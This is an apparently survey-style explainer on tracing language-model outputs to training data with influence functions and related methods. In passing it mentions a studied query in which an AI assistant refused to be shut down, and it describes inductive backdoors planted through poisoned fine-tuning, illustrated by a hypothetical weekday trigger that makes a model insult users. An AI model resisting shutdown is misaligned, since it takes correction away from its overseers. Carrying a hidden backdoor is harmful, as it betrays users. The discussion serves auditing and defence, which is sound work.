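# Tracing a language model's inferences to facts scattered across its training documents

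## Inferences that no training document states

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a language model, such as its answer to a question. This looks simple when a document states what the model later repeats. But a model can also combine facts from several training documents to reach a conclusion that none of them states, even when none of them is in its prompt. Such a conclusion is an out-of-context inference, and it is unclear whether attribution can find all the documents behind one.

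*Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a chat model (trained it further on a narrow set of documents) to predict distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". When asked what City 50337 was, the model could answer Paris. That answer is a latent fact, meaning that many observations together imply it but no single one does.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models that a fictional Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models mostly succeeded when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately and had learned the two facts from separate documents, they did no better than chance. They could often answer immediately if one of the facts came from their original training, so models can sometimes combine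 facts without writing out the intermediate step.

In a backdoor attack, a model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, then produces the output that the attacker chose (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*). Attackers usually install a backdoor by adding poisoned training examples that contain both the trigger and the output. An inductive backdoor has no such examples, because the model generalises to the trigger. Suppose, hypothetically, that every fine-tuning prompt is marked with a weekday and the answers grow curter from Monday to Friday. The model might then answer a prompt marked "Saturday" with an insult, even though no training example contains either the word "Saturday" or the insult.

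A text search is of little use for any of these. One such search tool is *OLMoTrace*, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built for the OLMo models, whose training data is open. It finds the longest stretches of a model's response that occur word for word in the training set, keeps the longer and rarer ones, and displays the documents that contain them. For the largest model it covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and it takes about four and a half seconds per response. If the model writes that the Space Needle went up for the 1962 World's Fair, the user sees pages with those words. But a search for a sentence identifying City 50337 as Paris finds nothing in the fine-tuning data, and a search for the label alone returns thousands of distance questions, none of which names Paris. If the response is the single word "Showing", a match can lead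 to documents about Hay's birthplace but not to the ones about the marriage. Liu and colleagues also warn users not to read a match as a cause of the output, or even as supporting evidence for it. A match shows that the words were available to the model, but it doesn't show what the model would have written without them.

### Attribution as a counterfactual question

Attribution asks what the model would have done had a given document been absent from its training. For a single document the answer is the leave-one-out effect, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, define as the change in the model's behaviour when one removes a training example and retrains without it. Researchers usually measure the behaviour as a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer in question. For a training document z and a query q:

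effect of z on q = loss on q after training without z − loss on q after training on everything

A positive value means that z helped. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after full training and 0.4 after training without z, the loss rises from about 0.22 to 0.92, and z has an effect of about 0.69.

The definition is clear, but applying it takes more computation than almost anyone has. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect for 50 text sequences in a training set of only 1,024, and repeated the whole exercise 50 times to average out the randomness of training, which took 2,550 training runs. The averaging is necessary because the effects are so small. In a leave-one-out experiment with a small network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that outputs varied so much from run to run that models missing different examples looked nearly alike, and only the averages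 showed a subtle difference. Most methods for large models therefore estimate the effect from a model that has already been trained. The most prominent are influence functions, which use gradients (the directions in which each example pushes the model's parameters) and need no retraining. Even these take too much computation to run on a full pretraining set, so *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) scored a sample of 5 million documents. Documents outside the sample could not appear in the results, even if they had a large effect.

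Documents with high scores can be direct evidence, which states the fact or shows the pattern that the model has learned, or indirect evidence, which supports it without doing either. The distinction comes from work on grammar. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a sentence indirect evidence for a grammatical phenomenon if it does not contain the phenomenon but has properties that are informative about it. In an example from Sindlinger and colleagues, a model might learn the grammar of "the boy hurt himself" partly from "the boy hurt his knee". The fine-tuning set contains no direct evidence of City 50337's identity.

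The scores are only estimates, and the strictest check available is to remove the documents a method has selected, retrain the model and measure whether its behaviour changes. One test in *DATE-LM* (2025) used training data with planted falsehoods, such as the claim that caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, came from Canada. The researchers removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity, retrained the model and counted how often it still gave the false answer. It gave the false answer less often after they removed the examples picked by attribution methods than after they removed those picked by the baselines.

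A test like this needs a control, because removing any large batch of text may do some damage. Dai and colleagues compare each removal with the removal of an equal number of random sentences, matched for length and word frequency. They keep the model's starting parameters and the order of the data the same.

Sindlinger and colleagues instead start with a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and filter out the sentences that carry it. They train one model with those sentences and one without, to confirm that the property came from them, and then check whether influence functions give those sentences high scores. This method provides a known right answer, but it assumes that specific examples carry the property and that it does not arise from interactions between examples. Sindlinger and colleagues concede that no filtered subset fully isolates something a model acquires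 by combining examples. Out-of-context inferences are mostly acquired this way, so the most controlled tests of attribution are the least informative about them.

### What "the full set of sources" can mean

To ask for all the sources of an inference is to ask for one of three things, and they can differ a good deal.

An inference could be traced to the set of documents that logically imply its conclusion. For City 50337, these would seem to include the distance documents. Three exact distances are normally enough to fix a point on the globe, so thousands of them contain an enormous number of small subsets that would each be sufficient. The distances in the experiment carried some noise, so a few more would be needed. But distances identify the city only for a reader who also knows where the other cities are and which city lies at that point. The model got that knowledge from its earlier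 training. A complete list of premises would have to include every document that taught it geography, and there is no obvious place to stop.

The source of an inference could also be defined as the set of documents whose removal changes the conclusion. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, which are used mostly to generate images, applies the counterfactual question to groups in this way: how would the model behave if the whole group had been absent during training? But documents can pass this test even when they are logically irrelevant to the conclusion. When Sindlinger and colleagues filtered out text about Warsaw, the resulting model correctly answered some questions about other capitals that the full model had got wrong. They attributed this to Warsaw no longer competing as an answer, which allowed the model to choose Prague for the Czech Republic.

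The last is a sufficient set of documents, meaning that a model trained on them from a given starting point will draw the conclusion. Documents may logically imply a conclusion without being sufficient in this sense. Balesni and colleagues' models perfectly recalled the two facts about Russ and Hay that together imply the answer, but could not produce it without writing out the steps. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 also failed to learn certain mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs.

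The Russ example shows how much these meanings can differ. Balesni and colleagues wrote each question and answer in 30 paraphrases, so suppose there are 30 documents on the marriage and 30 on the birthplace. For simplicity, suppose also that the model may write out its reasoning and needs to have seen only one document for each fact. Then any of the 900 pairs with one document from each group is sufficient. Removing all 30 documents from either group destroys the answer. Removing any single document does nothing, because 29 others state the same fact, so the leave-one-out effect is zero for every one of the 60 documents that taught the model the answer. A search for the smallest set of documents whose removal destroys the answer would do better, but it could stop after finding the marriage documents and miss the ones on Hay's birthplace.

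Here, the contributing documents of an inference are those whose joint removal would eliminate it. If removing any one of several different groups would do this, as with Russ, a full account has to include all of those groups. Finding them by trial is impractical, because even 1,000 documents contain about 2.6 × 10²³ different groups of ten. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes how influence functions avoid this search by adding up the scores of single documents. But in the simplified Russ case, adding up exact leave-one-out effects would give zero for a group whose removal destroys the answer.

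Repetition also makes tracing harder in practice. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts, varied how many documents taught each one, and measured what share of those documents a method placed at the top of its ranking. As the number of documents per fact rose from one to fifty, the share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a gradient-based method, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, an influence-function method. Yu and colleagues trace much of the loss to averaging scores over every token in a document, which dilutes the contribution of the few tokens that carry the fact. They recovered a large part of it by changing how the scores are computed. However, most of these facts had documents that taught them outright, which makes them easier to trace than latent facts.

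### Why auditors care

Anyone who has to vouch for a model has two reasons to want to trace its inferences to training data. The first is hidden behaviour. Developers increasingly build on third-party fine-tunes, open weights and other training steps that the user cannot observe, any of which can leave behind a behaviour that stays dormant on ordinary inputs. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the auditor who receives the finished model knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Attribution becomes useful only once someone has found the behaviour and wants to know which data to remove and whether the remaining data would bring it back. Reviewers can look for the poisoned examples behind an ordinary backdoor, but each example behind an inductive one may look harmless when read alone.

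The other reason is dangerous knowledge. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), frontier developers increasingly filter their pretraining data, though they struggle to label it well at that scale. In the pipeline from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a list of blocked terms flags documents that may bear on biological threats, and a trained classifier then decides which of those to drop. A pipeline like this considers one document at a time. *Connecting the Dots* warns that a developer could delete every statement of a hazardous fact and still leave enough hints for a model to infer it, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. There are older signs that filters miss things. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes showed knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data, including some basic French.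 If attribution could reliably recover indirect evidence, a developer could check what a filter had left behind. Without that check, the absence of explicit statements is weak assurance that the model does not know the fact.

Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions may identify the wrong data, and that people who act on the result could remove harmless documents, pay the wrong creators or blame someone who had nothing to do with the behaviour.

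Researchers disagree about how well attribution methods can trace such inferences to training documents. Some expect influence scores to rank the responsible documents near the top, and better approximations to rank them higher still. Others, drawing on work such as *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that influence spreads out as models grow, until each answer depends slightly on many documents and no short list can account for it. Still others think it is a mistake to score documents one by one, and would score them in groups or, as in *Concept Influence* (2026), by their effect on a concept the model represents internally.

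## The case for ranking documents by influence

Influence scores rank documents by their effect on the model's answer, so a document can rank highly even if it shares few or no words with that answer. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) tested a 52-billion-parameter model on a response in which an AI assistant refused to be shut down, and found that one of the most influential passages described a man struggling to survive in a desert. A text search would have been unlikely to return that passage. If influence scores can connect texts this different, they might also connect a latent fact to the observations that imply it. On this view, the mistakes in the scores come only from approximation.

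### Deriving the influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, for models much simpler than neural networks. The derivation that Grosse and colleagues give starts from a model whose parameters θ* minimise the average loss over N training documents. It then adds a small extra weight ε to the loss on one document z and lets the parameters settle at the new minimum:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises (average training loss + ε × loss on z)

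The extra term pushes the parameters in whichever direction lowers the loss on z. As they move, the average loss over all the documents begins to rise and pushes back, and they stop where the two forces balance. How far they get depends on the curvature of the average loss. The Hessian, H, is the matrix that records this curvature, and for a small shift the gradient of the average loss changes by H times the shift. At the new minimum the total gradient must be zero:

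H × shift + ε × ∇L(z) = 0, so shift = −ε × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. To find out what the shift does to a query q, one multiplies it by the gradient of the loss on q. Removing z corresponds to setting ε to −1/N, because each document has a weight of 1/N in the average. The two minus signs cancel:

effect of z on q ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

This estimates the leave-one-out effect, and a positive value again means that z helped. The factor 1/N is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

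The document gradient shows which parameters a training step on z would change, and in which direction. The query gradient does the same for q. If the two point the same way, fitting the document also improves the answer. This can happen even when the texts look different, because the formula compares their effects on the parameters. The inverse Hessian between them accounts for the rest of the training data. Where the average loss curves steeply, moving the parameters would quickly raise the loss on other documents, so z can hardly move them, and the inverse Hessian shrinks the gradient in that direction. It magnifies the gradient in flat directions, where moving the parameters has little effect on the average loss.

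A model with one parameter shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the model learns the average of ten numbers, the average is 5, one of the numbers is 14, and the loss is half the squared error. Removing the 14 lowers the average to 4, while the formula predicts 4.1. For a query of 6, the loss rises by 1.5, while the formula predicts 0.9. The formula is off because it extrapolates in a straight line from the original model. Removing one document from millions is a much smaller change than removing one number from ten, so this particular error should matter less for a language model.

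### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Practical methods differ mainly in what they use in place of the Hessian.

The option that takes the least compute is plain gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly. A variant called TracIn adds up the similarity at several checkpoints saved during training. Leaving out the Hessian makes the results worse, though. When Grosse and colleagues tried plain gradient similarity on an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages had no noticeable relationship to the query.

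EK-FAC approximates the Hessian separately for each layer of the network and ignores curvature between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its share of the Hessian would still have a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates that share using two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its outputs do. This works only if the inputs and the gradients are roughly independent. The two matrices supply a set of directions for the whole layer. EK-FAC measures how much the gradients vary along each direction and uses that as the curvature. Grosse and colleagues applied it to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

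Even if the Hessian takes little compute, ranking documents by influence still requires a gradient for every candidate document. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing these for a whole pretraining set would take as much compute as pretraining, and that a naive approach would repeat the computation for each query. One remedy was to score only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This filter gives up much of the advantage over text search, and they acknowledge that it misses some of the most interesting cases. The other remedy was to compress the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then compare each document gradient with all of them at once. This made it practical to scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, still only a fraction of the pretraining data.

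Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compressed the document gradients as well. Their method, TrackStar, processes every document and query in the same way:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for all parameters except the token embeddings.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the training algorithm has already estimated, so that a few unusually large entries do not dominate.
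3. Use a random projection to compress the billions of entries to 65,536 numbers.
4. Apply a correction for curvature, which also shrinks whatever the queries have in common, such as the template of the question.
5. Scale the result to length one, so that a document can't rank highly just because its gradient is large.

The score is the dot product of the two results. The compressed document gradients do not depend on the query, so they can stay on disk and be reused for later queries. Chang and colleagues indexed all 365 million passages (about 160 billion tokens) on which they had trained an 8-billion-parameter model. The index took up 87 terabytes.

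More careful approximations seem to help. When Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods, K-FAC (EK-FAC without the final correction) did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

### Which counterfactual the scores estimate

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Large models have so many parameters that many different settings fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions. The Hessian then has no inverse, because inverting it would mean dividing by zero. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, partly to save money and partly to avoid overfitting. At such a point the curvature can be negative, and the formula's meaning becomes unclear.

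Grosse and colleagues use a standard repair. They replace the Hessian with a version that never has negative curvature, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction so that none is zero. An inverse now always exists, but the result estimates a different counterfactual. It describes how the finished model would change if one minimised the sum of these terms:

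change in outputs on the training data + ε × loss on z + (λ/2) × squared distance from the final parameters

The method adjusts the finished model to fit z slightly better while keeping everything else as close as possible to where it was, without removing a document or retraining from the start.

Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against this counterfactual, not against retraining. On the 810-million-parameter model, its scores matched the counterfactual about as well as those of a much slower standard method, and better than plain gradient similarity. They did not test how well the counterfactual reflects what happens in training, and they expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network. That could be a serious gap for out-of-context inference, because if a document helped the model learn early in training how to combine two facts, a small adjustment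 to the finished model might not reveal the document's influence.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that methods often disagree because they estimate different things, and not only because some are less accurate. In their account, an influence score has no definite meaning until one specifies the behaviour to explain, the change to the training data and the process by which the model responds to that change. They classify the common methods like this:

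| Method | Behaviour | Change | Response of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the query | Extra weight on the document | One training step |
| TracIn and similar methods | Loss on the query | Extra weight on the document | Effects added up over training |
| Influence functions | Loss on the query | A tiny extra weight on the document | Settles at a nearby optimum |
| Leave-one-out | Any behaviour of interest | Removal of the document | Full retraining |

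To separate the two sources of disagreement, Li and colleagues used an image classifier simple enough to have a unique optimum, which let them compute these quantities accurately. The influence-function ranking was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from a single training step. Removing an example and giving it extra weight also produced different rankings. There was approximation error too, and it grew with the size of the change. But because the quantities themselves differ, better methods will fix the rankings only if they approximate the right counterfactual.

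How well a ranking works depends on which behaviour is measured. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on science questions, and gave some of the training examples wrong answers and others mismatched explanations. They graded each ranking by its average precision, where 1 is perfect. Scores based on the answer alone found the wrong answers with a precision of 0.64 to 0.94, while scores based on the loss over the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13. Measuring the explanation worked better for finding mismatched explanations. Plain gradient similarity reached 0.60 using the explanation and 0.24 using the model's preference for the right answer over its nearest rival. Li and colleagues also planted a backdoor that worked only in certain contexts. TracIn found the poisoned examples with a precision of 0.87 when it measured the answer and 0.48 when it measured the whole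 response. Someone tracing the answer "Paris" for City 50337 would therefore do better to measure that word than the sentence around it.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian altogether. They take many noisy training steps from the finished model, with a penalty that keeps the parameters near their final values, and record the loss on every document and query along the way. If the losses on z and q tend to rise and fall together, z probably supports q:

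change in the loss on q per unit of extra weight on z = −covariance(loss on z, loss on q)

The quantity has a minus sign because extra weight on a helpful document lowers the loss on the query. When the Hessian is invertible, the largest term is the classical influence function, and the remaining terms capture effects that a linear estimate misses. Applied to single tokens in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the method linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three", pairs that comparing spellings would not match.

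Kreer and colleagues report that their method predicts the results of retraining about as well as the best classical methods. It needs less compute than EK-FAC for a few queries or for scoring individual tokens, but more for many queries over whole documents, because the model has to process every document and query at each recorded step. The strength of the penalty and the amount of noise help define the quantity the method estimates, and Kreer and colleagues say there is not yet a rigorous way to choose them.

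### From fact tracing to influence

To test whether any of these scores point to the right documents, researchers need cases where they know the source. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues built a benchmark of such cases, FTRACE, in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences and focused on facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They counted the sentences that expressed a fact as its sources.

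One study compared attribution methods with BM25, a standard search score that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. It scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the position of the first correct document, so a score of 1 means that a correct document always comes first. BM25 scored 0.78, although it doesn't use the model. TracIn scored 0.62 at best, a method that compares the model's internal representations scored 0.64, and the best combination of the two scored 0.68. The setup made attribution easier, because each method only had to rank a few hundred candidates that included all the correct sentences.

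In other ways, the test put attribution methods at a disadvantage. The questions and the source sentences often used the same words, which favors BM25. The model may also have already partly learned some of the facts, in which case the sentences stating them produced only weak gradients, a problem known as saturation. And the benchmark's labels mostly cover literal statements of a fact. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a model that learns that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu. A method could lose marks for correctly identifying that sentence as the source.

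Akyürek and colleagues therefore made a second dataset with invented facts about invented entities. Each entity was named only by a number, written sometimes in Arabic and sometimes in Roman numerals, so "entity-3300" in a question might appear as "entity-MMMCCC" in its source. They also assigned the relations between entities at random, so the model could not infer one fact from another. On this dataset, TracIn scored a perfect 1.00, compared with 0.88 for BM25. On average, 99.5 percent of TracIn's ten highest-ranked sentences were correct, compared with 52 percent of BM25's.

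This is good evidence that gradients can match a fact to its source when the wording differs. It is much weaker evidence about out-of-context inference, which the dataset was built to exclude. Every fact in it has sentences that state it outright. The small set of candidates is another reason for caution. TRAK, a related gradient method, scored about 0.40 when Chang and colleagues tested it with 300 wrong candidates per question, but only 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences in their collection.

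Chang and colleagues then ran the largest of these tests, searching the 8-billion-parameter model's entire training set for the sources of 5,415 facts. They used a separate model to judge whether a passage stated the fact. BM25 again ranked such passages higher, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 against 0.34 for TrackStar. Still, for about half of the facts, TrackStar's top ten of 365 million passages included at least one that stated the fact.

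They also took one more training step on a retrieved passage, starting from the finished model, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose, which FTRACE had not measured. TrackStar's top ten passages raised it by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and BM25's by 0.83. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points and those chosen by TrackStar raised it by 0.90, so BM25's choice of passages was not the reason for the gap. The passages that stated a fact were often not the ones that most increased the model's probability of producing it.

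### Why influential documents may not state the fact

One explanation is that models rely on other evidence. A model with little information about a person can guess from the name. For one of Chang and colleagues' questions, the correct answer was that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The first name may have been enough to suggest Ethiopia. Other passages mentioned only the answer, and may have made the model more likely to give it. For another question, the correct answer was that a man's native language was Dutch, and the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. An auditor would want to find that kind of indirect evidence, but a benchmark that rewards only direct statements counts it as a mistake.

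The model's errors fit this explanation. Chang and colleagues took the 1,592 questions that the model got wrong and looked for the sources of its answers. Only 7 percent of the top passages stated the model's answer, and many of these answers were correct in another sense, such as calling the comedian Ricky Gervais an actor. Far more of the passages matched only part of the question or answer, as one would expect if the model was guessing. The gap also narrowed as models grew and trained on more data, because more of the top passages stated the fact. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models rely more on direct evidence for factual answers, though it could also be that the method works better on more capable models.

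But the method itself causes some of the gap. The top-ranked passage for the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit was an advertisement for a podcast about games and comics. Long passages that repeat a word many times can also score highly, because their gradients add up over the whole text. Scaling every gradient to the same length creates the opposite problem. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments with facts, 22 percent of the most influential sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single mention more weight when the text around it is very short.

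The test that favours TrackStar is also biased towards gradient methods, because it measures the effect of one extra training step on the finished model, which is close to what those methods estimate. A sentence that taught the model a fact early in training may have little effect later because the model already knows the fact. Yet removing that sentence and all others like it before training might have stopped the model from learning the answer. A small effect at the end of training therefore doesn't show that a document was unimportant earlier. Prior knowledge can't explain all the results, though, since the model got more than a quarter of the questions wrong and is unlikely to have learned those facts well.

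The gap is therefore probably part discovery and part error, and an auditor cannot separate the two from the scores alone. The Amsterdam passage and the podcast advertisement each ranked first in their lists. A reader can tell which makes sense as evidence only because the link between Amsterdam and Dutch is already familiar. For an inference that nobody anticipated, an auditor would need to retrain the model to learn which documents mattered.

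## The case that influence spreads out as models grow

A ranking of documents helps an auditor only if the documents near the top account for much of the behaviour. Two older studies supply most of the evidence that influence may be too spread out for that, one by Grosse and colleagues (2023) and the other, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024). Before the 2023 study, nobody had applied influence functions to a model with more than about 300 million parameters.

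### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues compared four language models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their queries ranged from simple statements of fact to arithmetic, code and role-play. Many came from conversations with an AI assistant that ran on a larger model than any of the four.

For the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences usually shared only a few words with the query. One query was a math problem about how many clips Natalia had sold over two months. A top sequence for the smallest model came from a lawsuit about the clips that hold up an elevator, while one for the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was a calculation of the average number of friends in a group. Another query was a conversation in which the assistant jokingly described Justin Bieber as prime minister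 of Canada. The smallest model's top 50 sequences all contained keywords from it, such as "Nickelback". The largest model's top 50 contained political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures.

Simple facts were an exception. For a query about how economists measure inflation, the most influential sequences often contained the necessary information even for the smallest model. The larger models that Chang and colleagues tested seemed to rely more on direct evidence for facts, so the shift towards abstract evidence may be limited to open-ended responses.

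Most of this comparison rests on examples that Grosse and colleagues chose. They usually left out sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, and they sometimes printed the second, third or fourth sequence in a ranking because it made a better illustration. Crowdworkers they asked to read the top few sequences for seven queries found most of them relevant, but relevance alone doesn't establish a trend with model size.

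They did measure one part of the trend. They took the ten most influential English sequences for each of two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same sequences again. In the smallest model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence rose gradually with model size. This small test suggests that text search will miss more of a larger model's sources, but it doesn't suggest that each source matters less.

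### How much influence the top sequences have

Grosse and colleagues also found that influence has a heavy-tailed distribution, with a few sequences scoring far above the rest. For most queries, the top 500 scores among more than 5 million sequences fitted a power law, in which the number of sequences above a given score falls by a constant factor each time the score doubles. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the query. That is statistically concentrated, but 1 percent of 5 million sequences is still 50,000. Grosse and colleagues call this measure very crude because it leaves out negative influence, and they suspect that it understates the concentration.

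The individual scores were small. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence reached 1 for any of the eight queries the researchers plotted. They concluded that the model had learned the responses from many sequences together, since the responses contained much more information than one such sequence could supply.

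However, a low score can also come from repetition, as it would for the documents about Russ and Hay. As a check, Grosse and colleagues ran six queries built on famous passages, and the top sequences always contained the passage word for word. For the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the top sequence contained the whole line but scored only 0.009, probably because the line appears so often in the training data that one more copy adds almost nothing. An auditor could find all those copies with a text search, but that would not work if thousands of different documents had each contributed a little.

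Some evidence suggests that individual scores shrink as models grow. For seven queries, Grosse and colleagues report an example sequence's score in both the smallest and the largest model, and the score is lower in the largest model every time, by a factor of 2 to 27. But they picked these sequences by hand. A larger model may also give the response a higher probability to begin with, which leaves less room for any one sequence to raise it.

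### Reversing the order of key phrases

The study's strongest controlled evidence concerns word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They then wrote many short sequences and estimated how much each would influence the answer "Zorald Pfaff".

Rewording made little difference as long as the name came after the description, but the influence dropped sharply when the name came first. Deleting the description from the reversed sentence had essentially no further effect, so the remaining influence came from the name alone, not from its link to the description. Deleting the name reduced the influence to nearly zero. An invented fact about a substance called gleem gave the same pattern.

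The effect also appeared in translation from English to Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues report that the influence of the top sequences fell by at least a factor of ten when the Mandarin came first. In the example they print, it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, but 0.030 is close to the 0.020 they measured for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the network processes text. Its lower layers first represent the words it has already read, and its upper layers then work out the details of the next word. A sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" changes how the model reads the name, but not how it predicts the name. They stress that they tested influence estimates and not training itself, so a model might learn to generalise across word orders in ways that the estimates miss.

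This matters for latent facts such as the identity of City 50337, because the distance questions never mention Paris, just as the shortened Astrobia sentences never mentioned Zorald Pfaff. If the same pattern held here, those questions would have influence scores near zero even if the model had relied on them entirely. The response about refusing to be shut down is a counterexample, since its most influential sequences shared few words with it. But that response ran to several sentences and expressed a general attitude, whereas "Paris" is a single word.

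### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues studied reasoning more directly, in two Command R models from the AI company Cohere. The models had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. The researchers used EK-FAC to score 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) sampled from across the pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both. The models wrote out their steps, and the scores measured each document's influence on the whole response.

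The researchers then looked for the answers among the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30 percent for the 35-billion-parameter model. For the reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice for the smaller model, both times with the steps in separate documents, and never for the larger one. Yet the sample did contain relevant material, since for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions they found the result of at least one step in documents ranked below the top 500.

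Ruis and colleagues attribute the drop from 55 to 30 percent to the questions, although it looks like evidence that influence spreads out with size. The larger model was asked more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

Many of the most influential documents for reasoning questions showed how to solve the problem. Documents that calculated a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others. For one pair of slope questions with different numbers, the influence scores of the 5 million documents had a correlation of 0.89. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation.

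Some of this came from the layout of the answers. Two slope questions with the same answer but different line breaks had a correlation of only 0.55. To test whether surface similarity explained all of it, Ruis and colleagues added control questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning, such as how many children are on a bus with 21 children. Most of these were uncorrelated, and the highest correlation was 0.38. Procedure therefore seems to matter, though the scores do not fully separate its effect from that of format.

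Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the loss on the answer, which measures how much information the answer contains, so that they could compare answers of different lengths. By this measure, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, and their influence varied less from question to question. The researchers take this to mean that models draw on a more general set of documents when they reason and depend less on each one.

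Influence can be low per document and still be concentrated in relatively few documents. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the top documents held a larger share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to be trained on a fact many times before memorising it, which would spread the influence across the many documents that repeat the fact.

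Their results also give little support to the idea that influence spreads out as models grow, though two models can't establish a trend in either direction. Influence per unit of information was generally higher in the larger model, even on questions that both models answered. They take this as a sign that the larger model learns more from each document, but the difference could partly come from the calculation. An answer contains less information when the model assigns it a higher probability, so the scores are divided by a smaller number. The results on the slope questions also give the idea little support. Of the 20 documents they identified that explained how to find a slope, 18 appeared in the smaller model's top-100 lists and only 8 in the larger model's.

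### What a diffuse ranking looks like

Influence is more diffuse the more slowly it falls from one rank to the next. The table gives illustrative arithmetic for 5 million documents, assuming that every document has positive influence and that influence falls by the same rule throughout the ranking.

| Influence falls as | Score at rank 500 compared with rank 1 | Share of the top 500 | Share of the top 1 percent |
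|---|---|---|---|
| 1/rank | 0.2% | 42% | 71% |
| 1/√rank | 4.5% | 1% | 10% |
| 1/rank^0.35 | 11% | 0.25% | 5% |

An auditor who read 500 documents would cover almost half of the influence under the first rule, but about a hundredth of it under the second. The top document outscores the rest by a clear margin in both cases, so the auditor could not tell them apart from the first page of results.

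The last row is close to what Ruis and colleagues found. They plotted influence against rank on logarithmic scales, where a power law forms a straight line, and fitted a slope to the top 500 documents for each question. The average slopes for different groups of questions were between −0.32 and −0.38. If influence fell as 1/rank, the slope would be −1, and if it fell as 1/√rank, the slope would be −0.5.

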